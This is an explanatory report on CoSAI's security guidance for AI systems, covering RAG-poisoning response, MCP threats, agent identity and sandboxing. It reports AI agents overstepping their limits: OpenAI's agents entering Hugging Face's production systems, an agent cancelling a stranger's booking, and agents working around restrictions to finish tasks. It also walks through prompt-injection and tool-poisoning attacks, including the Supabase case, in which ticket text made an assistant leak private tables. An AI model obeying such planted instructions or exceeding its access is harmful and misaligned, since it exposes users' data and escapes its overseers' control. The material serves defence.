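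The framework follows the usual phases of incident response, and CoSAI provides six sample playbooks, step-by-step plans for responding to particular attacks. One covers Poison-RAG, an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model, which uses them in its answer.

An online shop might use a RAG chatbot to recommend products and let outsiders suggest descriptive tags for each item. A competitor could add misleading tags to a popular pair of boots so that the chatbot no longer finds them when customers ask for boots. The attacker needs no access to the model, and any signature on its files would still be valid because the files are unchanged. The research behind the playbook found that hiding popular items in this way was easier than promoting obscure ones.

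**Preparation.** The shop should already have a list of its models and their owners, and have decided who can take a model offline. CoSAI recommends quarterly practice exercises. It also advises keeping secure backups of models and embeddings (the lists of numbers the software uses to compare items by meaning) and regularly testing that the backups can be restored.

**Detection and analysis.** An ordinary web log might show only that a customer used the chatbot and received an answer. CoSAI wants companies to record much more:

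- the full prompt and response
- the name and version of the model
- the documents that the software retrieved
- any tools that the model called
- the user's identity and session

Investigators need these details because the model may answer differently if they repeat the conversation. The record of retrieved documents would show the shop when the boots disappeared from the results. If the shop checked only whether recommendations were relevant, it could miss the attack, because the chatbot would still suggest other boots. The shop also needs to track how often each product appears.

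Such logs are expensive to keep and full of personal information. CoSAI recommends privacy controls and advises companies to set retention periods when they design the system. Someone must also act on what the logs show. One of CoSAI's case studies is the 2019 Capital One breach, in which data on more than 106 million people was stolen. The bank had logs of the intrusion but learned of it from an outsider.

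**Containment.** The right response depends on the type of system:

| System | Ways to contain an attack |
| --- | --- |
| Simple chatbot | Check inputs more strictly, filter outputs and make the model's answers less random |
| Chatbot with memory | Clear the memory and isolate users' sessions |
| RAG system | Quarantine the suspect data and check what the software retrieves |
| AI agent | Disable its tools and reduce its permissions |

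CoSAI advises copying the evidence first, including the model's weights and the state of the database, because clearing a memory or deleting a document can destroy the only trace of an attack. Containing an agent also depends on keeping permissions outside the model, which is the subject of the zero-trust paper CoSAI released in September 2026.

In the Poison-RAG playbook, the shop removes the affected item from the search index and alerts the staff who check tags. Here, removal completes the competitor's work by hiding the boots altogether, though it would be sensible if the attacker were promoting a dangerous product. Restoring the last trusted set of tags would be a better first step, if the shop had kept one.

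**Eradication and recovery.** Staff review the tags by hand and remove the false ones. The shop then recomputes the embeddings and rebuilds the index. It doesn't need to retrain the model, because the poison was only in the data that the software searched.

Recovery is much harder if the model was trained on poisoned data. The shop would have to return to an earlier version or train a new one on clean data. A signature can confirm that a backup is the version the shop saved, but the shop still has to establish that the backup predates the poisoning. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before restoring the service, then bringing features back gradually under closer monitoring.

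After an incident, the team should meet within one or two weeks to review what went wrong and update its plans. It may also have to notify regulators, for instance if the attack exposed personal data.

The playbook is less detailed than the general guidance around it. It has no steps for copying evidence, looking for other items tagged by the same person or finding out which customers received bad recommendations. It also relies on a "Tag Anomaly Detector" to detect the attack but doesn't explain how to build one. A shop would need to add the missing steps and work out how to build the detector.

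CoSAI wrote the playbooks in the style of CACAO, an OASIS format that lets security software run a response plan automatically. But five of the six, including the one for Poison-RAG, use a "decision" step that is not in the framework's own list of CACAO step types. A security team would probably have to rewrite them before its software could run them.

The framework also covers incidents that CoSAI's charter excludes, including algorithmic bias, disinformation and the use of AI to write phishing emails. But the six playbooks all deal with security attacks, so a company that wants one procedure for everything that goes wrong with its AI systems would find no detailed plan for handling a bias complaint.

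## Guidance for securing AI agents

Disabling an agent's tools can contain an attack already under way. Workstream 4 works on how to give an agent tools safely in the first place.

### Why agents strain ordinary security

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance when the program may read a file or make a payment, whereas in an agent, a language model decides based on text it has just read. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone who controls some of that text can influence the agent without touching its code. A security team can review the code before release but can't list everything the agent might do.

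Some familiar protections work less well for AI agents. A login check can confirm that a request came from the company's own agent, but not that the agent is still doing what its user wanted. A person could approve every step, but this would lose most of the speed that makes the agent worth using. CoSAI (2025) warned that such approval can become "security theater" when reviewers get tired.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) presents 11 case studies of real attacks on agents and argues for established security practices, such as working out, before building a system, what an attacker could do.

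### The 2025 principles

In July 2025 CoSAI published three principles for agents that are "secure by design":

- **Human-governed and accountable.** Builders should set limits on the agent's authority and decide which actions are risky enough to need a person's approval. They should also settle who is accountable for what before development starts.
- **Bounded and resilient.** Builders should give the agent only the data, tools and computing power that its purpose requires. They should also plan how it will fail, for example by stopping or by falling back to a few predictable functions.
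- **Transparent and verifiable.** Builders should check where models and tools come from, and record the agent's inputs, plans, tool calls and outputs so that staff can detect and investigate problems.

The principles are too general to test a product against. For example, a vendor could claim "meaningful control" over almost any agent with an off switch. The principles are useful mainly for their approach, which is to assume that the model will sometimes go wrong and to limit the consequences.

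### The Model Context Protocol paper

Workstream 4 applied this approach in most detail to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data. CoSAI's board approved the resulting paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), on 8 January 2026. Its three editors came from Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA, so Anthropic helped to assess its own protocol. CoSAI was still fairly blunt, criticising MCP, for example, for making authentication optional.

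MCP works like this:

1. The user works in a **host**, such as a coding assistant.
2. The host runs a separate **client** for each connection to a **server**.
3. Each server offers tools, such as a database search, and describes them in ordinary language.
4. The model reads the descriptions and the user's request, and chooses a tool.
5. The client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool.

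An attacker can reach the model through the descriptions in step 3 or the results in step 5. The servers themselves can also have ordinary software flaws. CoSAI sorts the threats into twelve categories:

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Authentication and identity | An attacker impersonates a legitimate agent |
| 2. Access control | A tool has more permissions than it needs |
| 3. Input validation | A server runs a command hidden in a file name |
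| 4. Boundary between data and instructions | The model obeys text in a document |
| 5. Data protection | Private records end up in a log |
| 6. Integrity | Someone alters a tool after the company has approved it |
| 7. Sessions and transport | An attacker intercepts messages |
| 8. Network isolation | Outsiders can reach a server meant for one computer |
| 9. Trust and privilege design | A developer relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests |
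| 10. Resource limits | An attacker runs up a large bill by triggering endless calls |
| 11. Supply chain and lifecycle | An employee installs a server that nobody has checked |
| 12. Logging and monitoring | Investigators can't tell what the agent did |

CoSAI also divides the individual threats into three tiers: seven specific to MCP, eight known threats that take a new form there, and 19 conventional threats. That makes 34, although CoSAI claims "almost forty" in the abstract and OASIS Open repeats the claim in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Molloy and Wampler, 2025), a summary for the AI Alliance, gives the correct total. Molloy is one of the leads of Workstream 4.

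The first tier is somewhat too broad, since it includes identity spoofing and servers with misleadingly similar names, both old problems in other software. The conventional threats probably deserve more attention than their place in the last tier suggests. CoSAI cites two failures of ordinary access control. A flaw at Asana, a maker of work-management software, mixed up data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations, and a WordPress plugin let users gain extra privileges on more than 100,000 sites.

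Three of the threats are particularly important for understanding agents.

In **tool poisoning**, an attacker changes a tool's description or settings. For example, the attacker might add text to a calculator's description instructing the model to read a private file before using the tool and include the contents in its request. The user sees only a calculator, and a scan for malicious code could miss the attack because the code may be harmless.

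**Over-reliance on the model** means building a tool that can do almost anything and expecting the model to use it sensibly. This is a design mistake because an attacker may trick the model, the model may get something wrong, or the company may later replace it with a weaker one.

CoSAI advises organisations worried about dangerous tool calls to lock the confirmation prompt on. This can cause approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. To avoid this, a company should reserve prompts for serious actions and automatically block or allow the rest.

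### The main controls and the Supabase case

CoSAI recommends many controls for MCP. The most important are probably these:

- **Least privilege**: give each server only the access it needs.
- **Delegated credentials**: issue a new, limited credential for each service instead of passing on the user's own.
- **Sandboxing**: run servers in a restricted environment. CoSAI warns that containers, a common way of packaging software, are not a strong security boundary on their own.
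- **Narrow tools**: let the model run one prepared database query, for example, instead of any query it can write.
- **Logging**: record which tools the model chose, with what inputs and in response to which prompt.

CoSAI gives the example of an AI coding assistant connected through MCP to a database hosted by Supabase. The database held private tables as well as support tickets, which customers could write. Researchers showed that when a developer asked the assistant to look at the tickets, instructions in a ticket could make it expose the private tables.

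*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an actual attack, but CoSAI describes it as a demonstration. In the paper's account, the database's rules stopped human support staff from reading the private table, but the assistant had a powerful credential that bypassed those rules. The assistant copied the secrets into the ticket, where the customer could read them.

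CoSAI blames excessive tools and privileges. The case fits at least four of its categories:

| Category | What went wrong | What would have limited the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary between data and instructions | The model treated a customer's text as a command | Filtering tickets for hidden instructions |
| Access control | The credential bypassed the database's rules | A credential limited to the tables needed |
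| Trust and privilege design | The tools relied on the model to choose safe queries | A tool that can only fetch tickets |
| Data protection | Secrets reached a page that the customer could see | Checking outputs for secrets |

The second and third controls are the most valuable because they work even when the model is fooled. Filters can miss an attack that is worded in a new way. Read-only access would have stopped the assistant from writing to the ticket, but the assistant could still have read the secrets and perhaps leaked them through another tool. Encryption and signed software would not have helped, since the server was genuine and correctly carried out the assistant's requests.

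Logging would have helped detect the attack after it happened. As Gaire and colleagues note, a support task does not require querying a table of secret tokens, so an alert on that query could have revealed the attack quickly.

These restrictions make an assistant less useful. A developer may connect an assistant to a database so that it can answer unexpected questions, which a tool that only fetches tickets can't do. A copy of the database without real customer data would often be a better compromise.

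### Other taxonomies and changes to the protocol

Gaire and colleagues, who work at several universities, divide MCP's security problems into eight categories that largely overlap with CoSAI's. CoSAI covers networks and logging in more detail, but the larger difference is that Gaire and colleagues add four categories of safety problems, including poor grounding in facts and conflicts between the policies of different components.

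CoSAI argues that MCP blurs the line between security and safety. For example, a model that invents a setting for a tool may send private data to a public log with no attacker involved. CoSAI excludes general model safety issues "beyond their security implications", so its scope might cover the leak but not a mistaken deletion. Least privilege would limit the damage from both, but a company that uses only CoSAI's list could forget to test for errors that involve no attacker.

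Shen and colleagues, at the company AIFT, list 38 threats. Many have the same names as threats in CoSAI's paper, which Shen and colleagues don't cite. Unlike CoSAI's list, theirs includes gradual manipulation of an agent's plans over several turns, and attacks in which one compromised agent misleads others. They included only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use.

They also checked five MCP security tools against their list of 38 threats and concluded that the tools together covered at most 18, but their results for the individual tools include only ten different threats. None of the tools covered instructions hidden in outside data, the method used in the Supabase case. Companies therefore can't yet avoid most of these design decisions by buying security tools.

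It is hard to tell whether CoSAI has influenced MCP itself. CoSAI recommends limiting each credential to particular operations, and says MCP's November 2025 revision has built-in support for defining such limits. That revision came out before CoSAI's board approved the paper containing this recommendation, but CoSAI was already working with the protocol's maintainers.

The protocol changed again on 28 July 2026. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, calls this its largest revision since launch. The revision builds in authorisation through OAuth, a common standard that lets one program act for a user without the user's password. This matches CoSAI's advice, but OAuth was such an obvious choice that the maintainers may well have chosen it anyway. Kale, a listed contributor to CoSAI's agent identity paper, argues that the revision also makes developers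 responsible for more of the security enforcement.

The January paper is now partly out of date. CoSAI describes each MCP connection as a continuing session in which the server keeps track of earlier messages, but the new protocol has a "stateless" core that doesn't depend on this. In July 2026 CoSAI listed a second version of its MCP guidance as coming soon, but it doesn't appear to have released it by early December.

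### Whose authority an agent acts under

When two contributors presented the MCP paper at RSAC, a large annual security conference, the audience mostly asked about identity. According to CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026* (2026), people wanted to know who was making a request when an agent acted for a user through several other systems.

The danger is a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing authority it holds for someone else. If an MCP server simply passes along a user's credential, any system that receives it can pose as that user.

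In its paper on agent identity, CoSAI separates an agent's own rights from those it borrows. When an accounts clerk asks an agent to process invoices, the agent receives a temporary credential that identifies both of them. This might allow it to view invoices and propose payments for one department. Three rules apply if the agent passes work to another agent:

- **Authority can't grow.** A second agent that checks invoices for fraud might receive permission to read one invoice, but not to propose payments.
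- **Chains have a maximum length.** The company decides how many times agents may pass a task on.
- **Cancellation spreads.** If the company withdraws the clerk's permission, every credential derived from it should stop working.

Each system should check delegated credentials itself rather than assume that an earlier system has done so. CoSAI suggests that these credentials last only seconds or minutes. This limits the value of a stolen credential, but revoking it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

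CoSAI gives a sample rule for payments. The agent may pay only if:

- it has the invoice role and is acting for an accounts analyst
- the amount is no more than 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- the risk score is below 70

This would block many frauds, but perhaps not the earlier example in which the agent changes a supplier's bank details, because a small payment to an approved supplier could pass every test and still go to the fraudster. CoSAI's design guards against this by giving the agent read-only access to purchase orders and no permission to edit supplier records.

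How much protection an agent needs depends on the risk. An agent that answers questions from public documents needs only an account with limited access and basic logs. One that handles payments needs nearly every safeguard in the paper, including human approval of actions that are hard to reverse. CoSAI advises companies to extend the identity systems they already have, starting by listing all their agents and ending the use of shared accounts. Yet it allows a "crew" of cooperating agents to share one account, which would make it harder to tell which agent made a mistake.

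The rules are also harder to apply between companies. A company can limit the authority it gives to another company's agent, but it can't control how that agent divides the work. The ODIS draft, CoSAI's proposed common standard for agent identity, may help if enough companies adopt it.

### Sandboxing and agents that overstep

In August 2026 CoSAI argued that companies should treat an agent as an insider threat, like an employee with access to secrets and important systems. The comparison is about what the agent could do, whether or not it has bad intentions. An agent may get around a restriction simply to finish a task.

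CoSAI therefore wants the operating system or other outside software to enforce the limits, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Its main recommendations are to:

- block network connections by default, and treat every permitted one as a possible leak
- keep passwords and keys where the agent can't read them
- check every tool call, file access and network request against a policy
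- store logs where the agent can't alter them
- test the restrictions before each deployment
- alert staff when an agent tries to cross a boundary

CoSAI notes that only after OpenAI disclosed an incident did Anthropic review 141,006 of its own past test runs and discover incidents there. The affected organisations had not noticed them either.

A sandbox also can't stop an agent from using its permissions wrongly. CoSAI gives the example of a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. The agent was allowed to use the booking system, which didn't check whose booking it was cancelling. The agent's credential should have covered only the user's own bookings, and the gym should have checked the credential.

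In most of the recent incidents that CoSAI lists, the agent used network access that someone had given it, deliberately or by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. For most companies, reviewing what their agents can already reach is probably more urgent than buying stronger isolation.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place within CoSAI's scope. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, although nobody had told them to attack a real target. The unauthorised access was a security breach, but it resulted from the agents' own conduct. CoSAI can try to contain such conduct but mostly leaves correcting it to AI safety researchers.

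### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in the same month, is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. NVIDIA also belongs to CoSAI, but Muncaster reported when the alliance launched that some of the industry's big names were missing from it.

The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to build a shared set of open models and tools for defence. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own equipment. This is a stronger position on open models than CoSAI takes, and it would be awkward for CoSAI, whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. It suits NVIDIA, which sells the chips companies use to run such models.

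The alliance's plan covers many of the same subjects as Workstream 4, including identity, policy, isolation and recovery. If both groups publish detailed advice on these, companies will have to reconcile it, as they already must with the competing schemes for shared responsibility. The two groups' work would fit together better if the alliance built tools that put CoSAI's advice into practice.

The alliance's most distinctive proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes it as a set of guidelines, but the alliance itself describes it as a confidential system for reporting incidents and near misses. The exchange would warn those affected and turn repeated failures into recommended controls. The proposal is still a draft open for comment.

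CoSAI's incident framework doesn't collect reports from different companies. The exchange could therefore provide evidence of how often each risk occurs, which CoSAI's risk map lacks. This would require companies to report their own failures and the alliance to publish enough of the results for others to use.
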